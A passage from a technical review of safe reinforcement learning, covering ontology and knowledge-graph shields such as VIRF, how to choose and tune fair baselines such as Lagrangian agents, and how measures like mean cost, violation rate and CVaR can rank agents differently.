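An ontology can save a lot of writing. If a kitchen has three appliances that must not contain metal and 40 kinds of metal object, a list that names every pair needs 120 rules. An ontology needs three rules and 40 statements about materials, and each new kind of metal object takes one more statement instead of three more rules. But a statement that is too broad can cause mistakes. If the ontology included "Every pot is made of metal", the reasoner would wrongly keep glass pots out of the microwave.

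A ProbLog program, like the one with the pedestrian rule, can also chain statements together and could reach the same conclusion about the pot. Wu and colleagues give other reasons for choosing OWL. The version they use guarantees that the reasoner will finish, whereas a program in Prolog, the language ProbLog builds on, can run forever. OWL also handles missing information differently.

### Unknown does not mean safe

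Suppose the robot detects a bottle but cannot read the label. Under closed-world reasoning, a program treats every statement it cannot prove as false, so if it cannot prove that the bottle holds a flammable liquid, it concludes that the bottle doesn't. Under open-world reasoning, which OWL uses, the program concludes nothing either way.

Wu and colleagues argue that closed-world reasoning is unsuitable for safety checks, and the bottle example shows why. In another of their examples, however, the error is harmless. If a plan needs a working stove and the stove isn't recorded as working, a closed-world program assumes it is broken and rejects a safe plan. Whether the error is dangerous or merely inconvenient depends on what the rule requires. A closed-world rule that allows only containers known to be microwave-safe would reject every unidentified container.

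Open-world reasoning also does not prevent harm by itself. Wu and colleagues point out that, without a suitable rule, nothing in an ontology implies that putting a cat in a microwave is unsafe. Their checking procedure approves a plan when no step produces a member of an unsafe class, so it approves any plan it cannot prove dangerous. They close part of this gap by treating some unknowns as hazards. For example, a running microwave is unsafe if it contains an object whose material is recorded as unknown, and the system then asks the user.

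A reinforcement learning agent can't ask a person at every uncertain step in a training run of half a million steps, so its designers have to decide in advance how to handle actions whose safety is unknown. They can block these actions, which may leave the agent with little to do in an unfamiliar kitchen, or assign each one a probability of danger, as a probabilistic logic shield does.

### Changing behaviour by editing a graph

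A knowledge graph stores facts by representing things as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026) proposes that an agent should consult such a graph at every step. People could then change the agent's behaviour by editing the graph instead of retraining its neural network. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments.

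The graph G has three parts:

- **Applicability rules** describe when an action makes sense, such as "only place items marked dishwasher-safe in the dishwasher". They guide the policy, but nothing enforces them.
- **Hard constraints** forbid actions. C(s, a, G) is 1 if action a is forbidden in state s, and 0 otherwise.
- **Soft preferences** put a cost c_P(s, a, G) on actions that are allowed but undesirable, such as noisy ones at night.

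The hard constraints determine the set of allowed actions:

A_G(s) = {a ∈ A : C(s, a, G) = 0}

A shield masks all other actions. The preferences change the reward to

r_G(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · c_P(s, a, G)

where λ is a weight.

For example, a constraint might forbid the delivery agent to enter any "school street" between eight and nine in the morning. If the town then adds to the graph the fact that Mill Lane is a school street, the allowed set will no longer include the turn into Mill Lane when the agent reaches it at half past eight, even though nobody has retrained the network. But the policy may still favour that turn, and may have had little training on the alternatives. Khandelwal and colleagues accept that an agent can perform poorly after such an edit, and suggest a limited amount of further training to fix this.

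Edits to preferences take effect more slowly, because a trained policy does not use the reward to pick actions. A change to r_G has no effect until the agent trains again. To change behaviour at once, the system has to reweight the allowed actions directly, an alternative Khandelwal and colleagues offer, or feed the graph to the network as an input.

The designer must also decide how the allowed set treats unknowns, because C must be either 0 or 1 even if the graph doesn't record whether Mill Lane is a school street. If the constraint applies only to proven school streets, the agent can enter Mill Lane.

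Khandelwal and colleagues propose three tests for editable agents. After an edit, researchers would measure how well the agent does its task with no retraining, whether it violates the new constraints, and how quickly its performance recovers with a given amount of further training. These tests would show whether edits work, but a shield with a plain list of rules might pass them too, since people can also edit a list. A graph has an advantage when one fact matters to many rules. If separate rules on entry, speed and parking all refer to school streets, one edit to Mill Lane's status in the graph changes what all of them require there.

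### Learning agents that use knowledge graphs

Some experiments have given knowledge graphs to reinforcement learning agents. In text games about safety, deep reinforcement learning agents (those whose policy is a neural network) performed better with safety hints from a "safety concept net" than without them. *Textually Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an IBM patent application described on the website Prosecution Insights, explains how a program can produce such hints. The program compares its information about the objects in the current scene with a graph of general safety knowledge. When an object's attribute is close in meaning to something in the graph, the program looks up the attribute's opposite and uses it to build a hint. For example, if a stove is "on", the hint might be to turn it off. The program then finds the available actions closest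 in meaning to the hint, and uses the hints to set a cost on the agent's actions.

Similarity of meaning is a looser link than logical inference, and it can connect words that are unrelated in the situation at hand. Comparing agents with and without hints also doesn't show whether the ontology itself helped, because only the agents with hints received any safety knowledge, and a plain list of hints might have worked just as well.

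Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2021), in *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, came closer to testing what a graph adds. Their agents tidied a house in text games, for instance by putting an apple in the fridge. Some agents could also look up objects in ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge. The agents trained on two-thirds of the objects, and the researchers then tested them on games with those objects and on games with the remaining third. Scores are fractions of the maximum, averaged over ten runs, for the games of medium difficulty:

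| Agent | Familiar objects | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Text and ConceptNet | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Text and hand-picked parts of ConceptNet | 0.88 | 0.71 |

ConceptNet raised both scores slightly, but the drop on unseen objects was 0.22 with or without it. The hand-picked facts helped more, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant part of the graph. On the hard games with familiar objects, however, adding ConceptNet lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.51, although Murugesan and colleagues write that the agent with commonsense knowledge did better in all cases. The games measure tidiness, so they cannot show a safety gain. The network also had to learn how to use the graph, with no reasoner to derive consequences from it.

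*The Mechanism Matters* (2026) tests whether the links in a knowledge graph matter. On small grid tasks in which the agent had to complete several steps before receiving any reward, a knowledge graph raised the share of separately trained agents that solved the task from 70% to 97%. Shuffling the links while keeping their number the same removed most of this benefit, both when the graph masked actions (p = 0.0001) and when it added guidance to the reward (p = 0.006), where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if shuffling had no effect.

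So the agents benefited from the graph's content, not just from having an extra component. But shuffling also makes the graph false, and a false list of rules would presumably fail too. Showing that the graph format itself helps would require giving another agent the same true facts as a flat list. A separate test on sepsis treatment, using recorded data, found no benefit from the graph.

### Planners that check their plans against an ontology

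Two recent robot planners use ontologies more fully, but neither involves reinforcement learning. *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action* (De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman, 2025) describes a planner that finds routes with a modified version of A\*, a standard algorithm that searches a map for the path with the lowest total penalty. An image-recognition network labels what the camera sees, and a program turns the labels into facts in an ontology with 31 classes, then checks these facts against 14 rules, such as one against entering a restricted zone. The modified planner adds a penalty to paths that pass near such zones.

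Compared with plain A\*, the modified planner increased the minimum distance from obstacles and restricted areas from 4.2 to 4.8 pixels and took about 3% longer to plan. Both planners had a rule violation rate of 11.8%. De Gasperis and colleagues explain that their violation check is insensitive to small changes in the path. The increase in distance may owe little to the ontology, because a simple map of restricted zones with the same added penalty could have produced it.

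Wu and colleagues tested their kitchen ontology as part of a system called VIRF (Verifiable Iterative Refinement Framework). A large language model (Gemini 2.5 in the main experiment) writes a plan, and the reasoner checks it as in the microwave example. If a step is unsafe, the system sends the model the rule that the plan breaks and the facts responsible, and the model writes another plan. For instance, if the feedback includes the fact that the pot is metal, the new plan can include pouring the soup into a glass bowl.

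Much of the ontology came from about 40 safety documents. A language model drafted 124 statements from them, and three experts accepted 92 over two days, some after corrections. The researchers added 13 general rules by hand and nine statements about basic actions. They then ran 210 kitchen tasks in a simulator, some safe and some that the robot should refuse.

| System | Plans with a hazardous action | Goals completed | Safe tasks refused |
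|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 9.8% | 59.1% | 14.4% |
| Planner with the ontology as text | 1.2% | 67.0% | 22.7% |
| VIRF, only knowledge from documents | 11.0% | 57.8% | 15.5% |
| VIRF, only hand-written knowledge | 1.0% | 70.4% | 23.7% |
| VIRF, rejection without explanation | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Full VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The full system produced no hazardous plans and completed the most goals. The version that rejected plans without explaining why was equally safe but refused many more safe tasks, so the explanations seem to have improved usefulness rather than safety.

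The other ablations (versions with a component removed) are less favourable to the ontology. Knowledge from documents made up most of the ontology but prevented almost no hazards on its own, while the hand-written knowledge prevented nearly all of them. One reason is that the simulator cannot reproduce some of the dangers the documents describe. It has no raw meat, for example, so the rules against cross-contamination never applied. The benchmark provides little evidence about the benefits of a broad ontology.

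Comparing VIRF with the planner that received the ontology as text doesn't clearly show whether formal reasoning works better than a plain list of rules. Their results differed by only 1.2 percentage points, or at most about three plans in 210. The text was a translation of the entire ontology, so it included general knowledge such as "pots are metal" as well as the safety rules. Unlike this planner, VIRF also received a description of the scene that a person had checked for errors. VIRF's advantage could come from the reasoner, the repeated attempts or the better description.

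VIRF's rate of zero hazardous plans also depended on the planner. With a smaller model, Qwen-72B, VIRF produced hazardous plans 1.3% of the time, compared with 11% for that model alone. With the much smaller Qwen-7B, it produced no hazardous plans, but it also completed no goals and refused 97.9% of the safe tasks.

For reinforcement learning, VIRF shows that a reasoner can find hazards that no single rule states, if the facts about the scene are correct. VIRF's image-recognition system identified objects with only 76.3% accuracy. VIRF avoided hazardous plans when given contradictory, unknown or missing facts, but it would not detect the error if a metal pot were identified as glass with high confidence.

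VIRF cannot show whether an ontology makes trial-and-error learning safer, because nothing in it learns by trial and error. Its language model can use an explanation to rewrite the plan, which an ordinary policy network cannot do. Its checks would also slow down training. Each step takes one to two seconds to check, so checking half a million training steps one at a time would take between six and twelve days. Storing the answers for situations that recur would reduce this time.

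### Separating the ontology from its rules

For a fixed set of objects, a program can write everything the ontology implies as a flat list. A shield with that list would block the same actions as a shield with the ontology, so the two agents would be equally safe. The ontology might still be easier to write and correct, but it can make the agent safer than the list would only when something changes, such as when the agent meets a type of object the list does not name.

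A fair experiment would train agents with the same algorithm, the same shield and the same sensors, and vary only the form of the knowledge. One agent would have a list of forbidden objects by name. Another would have a single rule against metal in a running microwave, with no knowledge of which objects are metal. The last would have that rule and the ontology. The test would then introduce metal objects that neither the training nor the list had included, such as a saucepan. What each shield does depends on what the sensors report:

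| Sensor report | List of names | Rule about metal | Rule and ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saucepan, made of metal" | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| "Saucepan" | Allows | Allows | Blocks, if the ontology says that saucepans are metal |
| "Unknown object" | Allows | Allows | Allows, unless a rule covers unknowns |

The ontology has an advantage over the simple rule about metal only in the second row. If experimenters used sensors that report materials and compared the ontology only with a list of names, they would credit the ontology with a gain that one well-written rule could have achieved. In the third row, a rule that blocks unknown objects would protect all three agents equally, so they would have to give it to all of the agents or to none.

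The test also needs safe objects that resemble dangerous ones, such as a glass saucepan. Otherwise an ontology that wrongly classifies every saucepan as metal would get a perfect score. Text games would be a convenient place to start because they name objects directly, which keeps recognition errors out of the comparison. In *SCERL*, Hoang, Ratnakar and colleagues propose a benchmark that combines text-based reinforcement learning with safety constraints. Researchers could adapt it by holding back some types of object.

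## Which baselines make the comparison fair?

Researchers can see what an ontology adds by comparing agents that differ only in the form of their knowledge. To show that guidance makes an agent safer than standard reinforcement learning does, they also need standard agents, and their choice of these can make the safety gain look large or small.

*SAGE-LLM* (2026) provides an example. It compares a drone controller built from a large language model and a knowledge graph with four reinforcement learning agents:

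| Controller | Success rate | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 92% | 90.57% |
| Collision penalty | 56% | 92.93% |
| Lagrangian | 60% | 97.52% |
| Recovery strategy | 64% | 98.29% |
| Language model with knowledge graph | 90% | 99.73% |

The knowledge-graph controller's safe rate is 9.2 percentage points higher than the reward-only agent's, but only 1.4 points higher than that of the agent with a recovery strategy. Most of the 9.2-point gap therefore comes from taking safety into account at all, which does not require a knowledge graph. The controller differs more clearly from the recovery agent in its success rate, which is 90% compared with 64%.

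An agent trained on reward alone isn't trained to avoid hazards that don't reduce its reward, so beating it on safety proves little. It still belongs in the experiment because its results show how dangerous the task is. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), when the task contained a single small hazard, plain PPO had nearly the same cost as Lagrangian PPO and another algorithm with a cost constraint. On such a task, beating the constrained agents on safety proves little more than beating plain PPO.

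### A baseline for each claim

Each baseline tests a different claim about the guided agent:

| Baseline | What a win over it supports |
|---|---|
| Reward only | The guided agent avoids hazards that an agent indifferent to safety runs into |
| Tuned penalty | Guidance works better than subtracting points for each violation |
| Tuned Lagrangian | Guidance works better than a penalty that training adjusts to meet a cost limit |
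| Rule-based controller without learning | Learning adds something to the rules |
| Same-knowledge baseline | How the agent uses the rules matters, as well as having them |

A fair comparison needs a baseline whose penalty for unsafe behavior has been tuned. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, all the agents gain 1 point for reaching the goal and lose 1 point for slipping into lava, and some also have a shield. The unshielded agent kept slipping throughout training. This shows that the shield achieved something that a penalty of 1 alone did not, but a larger penalty might also have worked. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries only two penalties, 1 and 1,000, and a good value could lie between them.

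A Lagrangian baseline also needs a suitable cost limit, since any limit above zero makes its problem easier than that of an agent whose rules forbid all harm. A limit of zero gives both agents the same goal, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that with a limit close to zero, an agent often either fails to improve or exceeds the limit anyway. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) instead sets the Lagrangian agent's limit to the average cost of an agent trained with a penalty. If both agents then have about the same cost, they can be compared on task success. A study of a guided agent could train the baseline once with a limit of zero to compare harm, and once with the guided agent's own cost as the limit to compare success.

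Studies of learning agents often leave out controllers that do not learn. Bista (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the strongest baseline in networks and control systems may be a rule-based controller or a classical optimiser. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a simple controller that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its distance to the car ahead and the difference in their speeds. It also includes ten licensed human drivers in a simulator. For the delivery agent, the equivalent would be a route planner that treats occupied cells as walls. If the planner delivered as many parcels as the learning agent and harmed nobody, the rules would be enough for safety, and learning by trial and error would only add risk.

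### Giving the standard agent the same knowledge

A same-knowledge baseline is a standard agent that receives the guided agent's safety rules in another form. Penalty and Lagrangian agents qualify if the same rules define the penalty or the cost. However, these agents learn that a cell is forbidden only after entering it, whereas a shield checks the cell before the agent enters it.

A closer match would give the standard agent's network the rule's verdicts as inputs. The delivery agent would get five extra inputs, one for each action, set to 1 if the action is unsafe under the rule and 0 otherwise. It would still have to ignore a few of these warnings to learn what they mean, but it could then apply what it learned to pedestrians anywhere on the map. If a shielded agent had fewer violations than this one, blocking unsafe actions would explain the difference better than extra information would.

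Besides the rules, designers may give the guided agent a model of the environment, ready-made manoeuvres or a scene description that a person has checked. A fair baseline gets these too wherever it can use them. That is not always possible, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes relevant baselines as hard to find because methods differ in their assumptions and guarantees.

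### Probabilistic option shielding against five baselines

Ascari and colleagues include most of these baselines in their experiments on the two street maps. Their method, probabilistic option shielding, addresses a weakness of the probabilistic logic shield, which usually looks only one step ahead.

The agent has four options, or multi-step courses of action, one for each direction. Each takes it to the next intersection. The agent chooses only at intersections, so the shield needs to know whether the whole stretch of road is safe. Ascari and colleagues define the safety of option o in state s as the expected product of the safety of its moves:

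P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s₀, a₀) · P(safe | s₁, a₁) · …]

If an option takes three moves with safety 1, 0.9 and 0.8, its safety is 0.72. Calculating this in advance would require a model of how the world responds to each move. Instead, a small neural network called a critic learns to estimate it. After each move from s to s′, training shifts the critic's estimate for s towards the target

y = P(safe | s, a) · [β + (1 − β) · P̂(safe | s′, o)]

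where β is the probability that the option ends at s′, and P̂ is the critic's current estimate. The logic program supplies P(safe | s, a).

If the agent drives up a street and enters a pedestrian's cell, the program rates that last move at 0, so the safety estimate for the cell just before the pedestrian falls towards 0. The next time the agent drives up the street, the estimate for the cell before that one falls too, because its target includes the lowered estimate. With repeated drives, the lower estimates spread back to the intersection, where the agent can still choose another street. The shield then reweights the options by their estimated safety, as the one-step shield does with single moves.

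Ascari and colleagues tested two versions. In one, the critic learns online, alongside the policy. In the other, it is already trained when the policy starts learning. The larger map has eight pedestrians during school time and a military zone that is always off limits. The smaller map has three pedestrians and the random repeated moves that can carry an agent past its intended stop. The five baselines were:

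- PPO choosing single moves, with reward only
- PPO choosing single moves, with the one-step shield
- PPO choosing options, with reward only
- PPO choosing options, with a penalty for each violation
- PPO choosing options, with a Lagrangian cost constraint

They trained every agent with ten seeds for 500,000 steps. On the larger map, only the reward-only and Lagrangian agents with options solved the task consistently. The guided agent with the online critic also solved it, with 87% fewer violations than the reward-only agent and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian one. With the pretrained critic, it had almost none. On the smaller map, every agent learned a nearly optimal route, and the guided agent reduced violations by these amounts:

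| Compared with | Online critic | Pretrained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, options | 80% | 99% |
| Penalty, options | 79% | 99% |
| One-step shield, single moves | 75% | 98% |

The online figures are the better evidence, because Ascari and colleagues do not state whether their totals include the steps and violations from pretraining. The critic learns which options are dangerous from moves into danger, so pretraining presumably caused violations too. If the totals leave these out, the 99% figure comes from comparing an agent that has already practised with agents that have not.

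At least on the larger map, the Lagrangian agent is a baseline with nearly the same knowledge as the guided agent. With correct rules and perfect sensors, the logic program rates a safe move 1 and an unsafe move 0, and the Lagrangian agent's cost gives the same information with the values reversed. The 83% reduction therefore seems to come from how the guided agent uses the information. Its critic stores old moves and learns from them repeatedly, while PPO discards its experience after each update. So a critic trained on the cost alone, without a logic program, might have done as well, but the baselines didn't include one.

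The comparison also left out a controller that does not learn. The start and the goal never change, and on the larger map every move goes in the chosen direction, so a planner with a map and the rules could presumably deliver every parcel without a violation. The agents start without a map, but the guided agent does rely on options that people wrote, and three of the baselines had the same options.

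#### The penalty and Lagrangian sweeps

Ascari and colleagues chose settings for the baselines by running sweeps, in which they trained an agent with many different settings and compared the results. The penalty sweep used five seeds for each of six penalties from 0.1 to 1. On the larger map, the agent couldn't deliver with any of these penalties, and average violations ranged from 139 to 147. Since the agent did deliver without a penalty, a useful value may lie between 0 and 0.1, a range they didn't test. The larger map therefore has no properly tuned penalty baseline. On the smaller map, violations ranged from 94 to 112, and all six agents reached the goal.

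The Lagrangian sweep covered four cost limits and four step sizes for the weight λ, with three seeds for each of the 16 combinations. The step size strongly affected the results. On the larger map with a cost limit of zero, the smallest step size led to 817 violations and consistent deliveries, while the largest led to 206 violations and no deliveries.

The guided agent's critic also has settings, which differ between the maps. On the larger map, the network has two layers of 64 units and a learning rate of 0.0005. On the smaller one, it has a single layer of 32 units, a learning rate of 0.002 and four times as many updates per decision. Ascari and colleagues report no sweep for these settings, so readers cannot tell whether the guided agent received more or less tuning than the baselines.

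### How much the settings change the baseline

Other experiments confirm that Lagrangian agents can vary widely in quality. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, varied the step size of λ on simulated robots. With small steps, the cost swung above and below the limit. Large steps kept the cost steady but lowered the return, because λ jumped between extremes. Adding a term from PID control that responds to the current excess cost gave good results over a wider range of step sizes. They also found that multiplying all rewards by ten had the same effect as dividing the settings for λ by ten, so settings that work on one task may fail on another with a different reward scale.

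Spoor and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, with 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed values of λ, from 0.1 to 10, and plotted return against cost. The upper edge of this plot, the Pareto frontier, shows the highest return these agents achieved at a given cost. At two cost limits per task, they then compared three ways of setting λ: the best fixed value, the basic update and PID control. Both experiments used ten seeds per setting.

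No method won at every limit. The table gives the average return for two of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets:

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed λ | Basic update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, limit 10 | 0.88 (11.9) | 0.59 (8.9) | 1.98 (10.7) |
| Pushing a block, limit 25 | 4.96 (28.1) | 4.38 (25.4) | 5.49 (20.4) |
| Four-legged walking, limit 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
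| Four-legged walking, limit 400 | 4,023 (506.3) | 2,727 (323.5) | 2,204 (376.7) |

Which method did better depended on the task and the limit, so testing only one limit could have favored either method. In the pushing task, only the basic update met the limit of 10, and only PID control met the limit of 25. In the walking task, PID control did best at the lower limit and the basic update did best at the higher one.

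Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing at least two limits per task, one where a slightly stricter limit greatly reduces return and one where it reduces return only a little. They ran PID control with a single configuration and without the derivative term, which reacts to how fast the cost is changing. Better settings might have changed which method won in some cases.

The settings that matter most may have nothing to do with safety. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a fast simulator with eight safety tasks and varied the settings of several algorithms one at a time, with three seeds each. These are the results for Lagrangian PPO on another block-pushing task, with a cost limit of 25:

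| Setting | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 25.3 | 24.6 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | 10.1 | 24.7 |
| Learning rate 0.001 instead of 0.0005 | 51.4 | 25.1 |
| PPO clip 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |

The learning rate alone changed the return fivefold, while the cost stayed almost the same. The clip, which limits how far each update can change the policy, had an even larger effect. When the step size of λ changed, the return varied only between 23.7 and 39.4, in runs longer than those in the table.

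The choice of settings affects which algorithm looks best. FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, had a return of 50.3 with its default settings, twice that of Lagrangian PPO. With the smaller clip, Lagrangian PPO overtook FOCOPS, whose return stayed at or below 71.2 in every setting Tomilin and colleagues tried. The defaults came from a version of PPO that other researchers had tuned for robots without safety constraints.

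Giving every agent identical settings is therefore not enough. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* copies its own method's settings to the baselines wherever they apply. This rules out some differences but may favour the method the settings were chosen for. Ascari and colleagues used the same learning rate and clip setting throughout and varied only the safety settings. If their maps resemble the pushing task in this respect, their Lagrangian agent could have been better than its results suggest.

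### A rule for equal tuning

Trying more settings for one method tends to improve its best result, even when the other method is equally good. Suppose the violation counts for different settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 6 settings will average about 13 fewer violations than a typical setting, and the best of 16 about 18 fewer. If researchers try 16 settings for their own agent and one for an equally good baseline, they should expect their agent to have about 18 fewer violations from tuning alone.

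Part of that lead comes from better settings, and part is luck, which disappears when researchers train the agent again. The results of Ascari and colleagues on the smaller map seem to show this. In the sweeps, the chosen Lagrangian agent averaged 77 violations and the chosen penalty agent 94. In the final comparison, the guided agent had 80% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent and 79% fewer than the penalty agent, which implies that the Lagrangian agent had lost its lead. Its 77 was the lowest of 16 averages, each based on only three seeds, so some good luck is to be expected.

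How researchers pick the winning setting matters as much as how many they try. The Lagrangian sweep on the larger map would give three different baselines under three different rules:

| Rule for choosing the setting | Violations | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest violations | 206 | 0 |
| Highest return | 835 | 0.610 |
| Fewest violations among settings that solve the task | 773 | 0.602 |

Ascari and colleagues used the last rule. If the final runs resembled the sweep, their 83% reduction left the guided agent with about 130 violations. Compared with the agent that had the fewest violations, the reduction would have been only about 37%, but that agent never delivered a parcel. Choosing by return alone would have given a reduction of 84%, though that rule could exaggerate the gain much more on a task with a steeper trade-off. For the penalty agent, Ascari and colleagues chose the value with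 the fewest violations. This made little difference, because no penalty agent succeeded on the larger map and all of them did on the smaller one.

A fair procedure follows from these problems:

1. Give every agent the same number of training runs for tuning, counting settings times seeds, and the same number of steps per run. Pretraining counts towards the total.
2. Let each agent's tuning cover its ordinary settings, such as the learning rate, as well as its safety settings. If the best value lies at the end of the range, or every value fails, extend the range.
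3. Before tuning, fix a minimum level of task success. For every agent, choose the setting with the least harm among those that reach this level.
4. Train the chosen settings again with new seeds, and report only those results.

The minimum return must be the same for every method and set before the agents are compared. If Ascari and colleagues had accepted a return of 0.4, which probably means that one seed in three failed, their rule would have picked a Lagrangian agent with 481 violations instead of one with 773.

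Shields also have settings. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a shield for insulin dosing that lowers the policy's score for an unsafe action by 5, 10 or 15. The paper uses validation data to choose one value for each learning algorithm, then keeps it fixed for all reported tests.

The guided agent's rules are also settings that can be tuned. If a designer watches a few training runs, sees the agent hit a cyclist and adds a rule about cyclists, those runs count as tuning. The baseline should then get the same number of extra tuning runs and a penalty for hitting cyclists.

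### When sweeps are too expensive

An obvious objection is that few research groups have enough computing power to do all this. The experiments by Spoor and colleagues took about 57,000 hours of processor time, or 148 days on a 16-core machine.

The objection is weak for small simulators. On Ascari and colleagues' laptop, 100,000 training steps of the Lagrangian agent took about 115 seconds. At that speed, their whole Lagrangian sweep for the larger map would take less than eight hours, and trying five more penalties below 0.1, with five seeds each, would take about four hours. Faster simulators are also making larger experiments practical. Tomilin and colleagues completed their main comparison in two weeks on a single graphics processor, and estimate that it would have taken close to a year on an older, widely used simulator.

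Researchers who test a guided agent on the tasks Spoor and colleagues used can also compare their own Lagrangian baseline with the frontier from that published sweep. If the baseline's return is much lower than a fixed λ achieved at the same constraint cost, it needs more tuning.

When training is slow, a little tuning is enough as long as every method gets the same amount. Zhang and colleagues compared five safe-learning methods on six tasks in one code base, using the same cost threshold throughout. This is a useful test of how well each method works without adjustment to the task, but the shared threshold may suit one method better than another.

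Researchers can avoid choosing a single tuning budget by reporting results for several. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a navigation method unrelated to safety. From a grid of 60 settings, it estimates an average success rate of 65% if a user tries one setting, 80% after 35 trials and 84% after 200. Three rival methods, tuned for the task, reached between 39% and 53%. For a safety claim, researchers would plot the lowest harm at the required level of success against the number of tuning runs, with a separate curve for each agent. If the guided agent is safe on the first try and the Lagrangian agent needs 40 runs to match it, the guided agent has an advantage that a comparison of fully tuned agents would not show.

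That advantage matters most outside simulators, where each run with a bad setting can hurt someone. A team training a delivery robot on real streets could tune every agent in the same simulator and then allow each the same small number of real runs. If the guided agent had the best safety results, the team could claim only that it was safer for that amount of tuning, because a standard agent with more tuning might be at least as safe.

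## Which measures show that one agent is safer?

Even against well-tuned baselines, the size of a safety gain depends on how researchers count harm, and different counts can rank the same agents differently. Suppose three delivery agents each complete 1,000 test episodes. Agent A enters an occupied cell once in each of 20 episodes. Agent B enters occupied cells five times in each of 10 episodes. Agent C never leaves the depot. A and B each deliver 900 parcels, and every episode in which they enter an occupied cell still ends in a delivery.

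| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Violation rate | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Task success | 90% | 90% | 0% |

Agent A has a lower mean cost than B but a higher violation rate. C does better than both on every measure of harm, but its low task success, the share of episodes in which an agent completes its task, shows that it is useless. Task success doesn't measure harm along the way, since all 30 bad episodes count as successes.

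### Mean cost and violation rate

If C_i is the total cost of episode i and N is the number of episodes, then

mean cost = (1/N) Σ C_i

violation rate = (1/N) Σ 1[C_i > 0]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Mean cost hides how the harm is spread over episodes, and the violation rate hides how bad each episode was.

Which of the two measures matters more depends on what a unit of cost represents. If every entry injures a different person, B injures 50 people and A injures 20, so A is safer. But some simulators add cost at every step of contact. B's cost of 5 could then come from a single five-step collision, and B would have 10 collisions to A's 20. Readers can't choose between the measures unless a study explains what triggers the cost and whether one event can trigger it repeatedly.

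The same disagreement appears in real results. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared their algorithm, SB-TRPO, with ten others on simulated robots. On a task in which a car pushes a box past hazards, SB-TRPO had violations in 29% of episodes and a mean cost of 14. P3O, a version of PPO that penalises costs above the limit, had violations in 24% of episodes but a mean cost of 28. Episodes with violations therefore had a mean cost of about 117 with P3O and 48 with SB-TRPO.

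An agent can meet its cost limit and still commit violations in nearly every episode, because a limit above zero allows some. Wagner and colleagues trained constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that tries to keep every update within the limit, on a swimming robot with a maximum speed. With a cost limit of 0, 99% of episodes were free of violations, but with a limit of 15, only 0.1% were.

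Studies also use the name "violation rate" for different quantities. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses the share of 100 test episodes that contain a violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds the cost limit. *CSPO* (2026) uses the share of training epochs, or batches of episodes, whose mean cost exceeds the limit, and leaves out the first 30% of training. Applied to A and B with a limit of 2 and epochs of 100 episodes, the three definitions give these results:

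| What counts as a violation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| An episode with any cost | 2% | 1% |
| An episode with a cost above the limit | 0% | 1% |
| An epoch with a mean cost above the limit | 0% | 0% |

So A's violation rate can be higher than, lower than or equal to B's. The paper on ADRC Lagrangian methods also measures severity as the average excess over the limit in violating episodes, which would be 3 for B.

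### The worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes. For costs, with α as the share of episodes to include:

CVaR_α = mean of the αN highest episode costs

With α = 1%, CVaR is the average cost of the ten worst episodes in 1,000, which is 1 for A and 5 for B. It identifies an agent that seldom does harm but does a lot at once. It doesn't measure anything outside the chosen share of episodes. If 100 of B's episodes had a cost of 5, rather than just 10 of them, its 1% figure would still be 5.

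CVaR can also be computed from the expected returns of whole policies instead of the costs of episodes. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which builds shields from fixed recordings, repeats each experiment 1,000 times, collecting new recordings and computing a new policy each time. It then averages the expected returns of the ten worst policies to measure what could happen to a user with unlucky data.

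In the largest test, a simplified Pac-Man maze with two ghosts that move at random, the ten worst shielded policies did better on average than the average unshielded policy, whatever the amount of data. In general, the shield improved the worst 1% more than it improved the average. Some of this advantage probably comes from giving the shielded method extra information about which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

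Return is an imperfect measure of safety. In these tests, only unsafe states have a negative reward, so a policy with a negative expected return must sometimes reach one. But a policy with a positive expected return can also reach unsafe states. If the goal is worth 1 and a hole −1, a policy that reaches the goal 60% of the time and falls into a hole 40% of the time has an expected return of 0.2, ignoring the discount.

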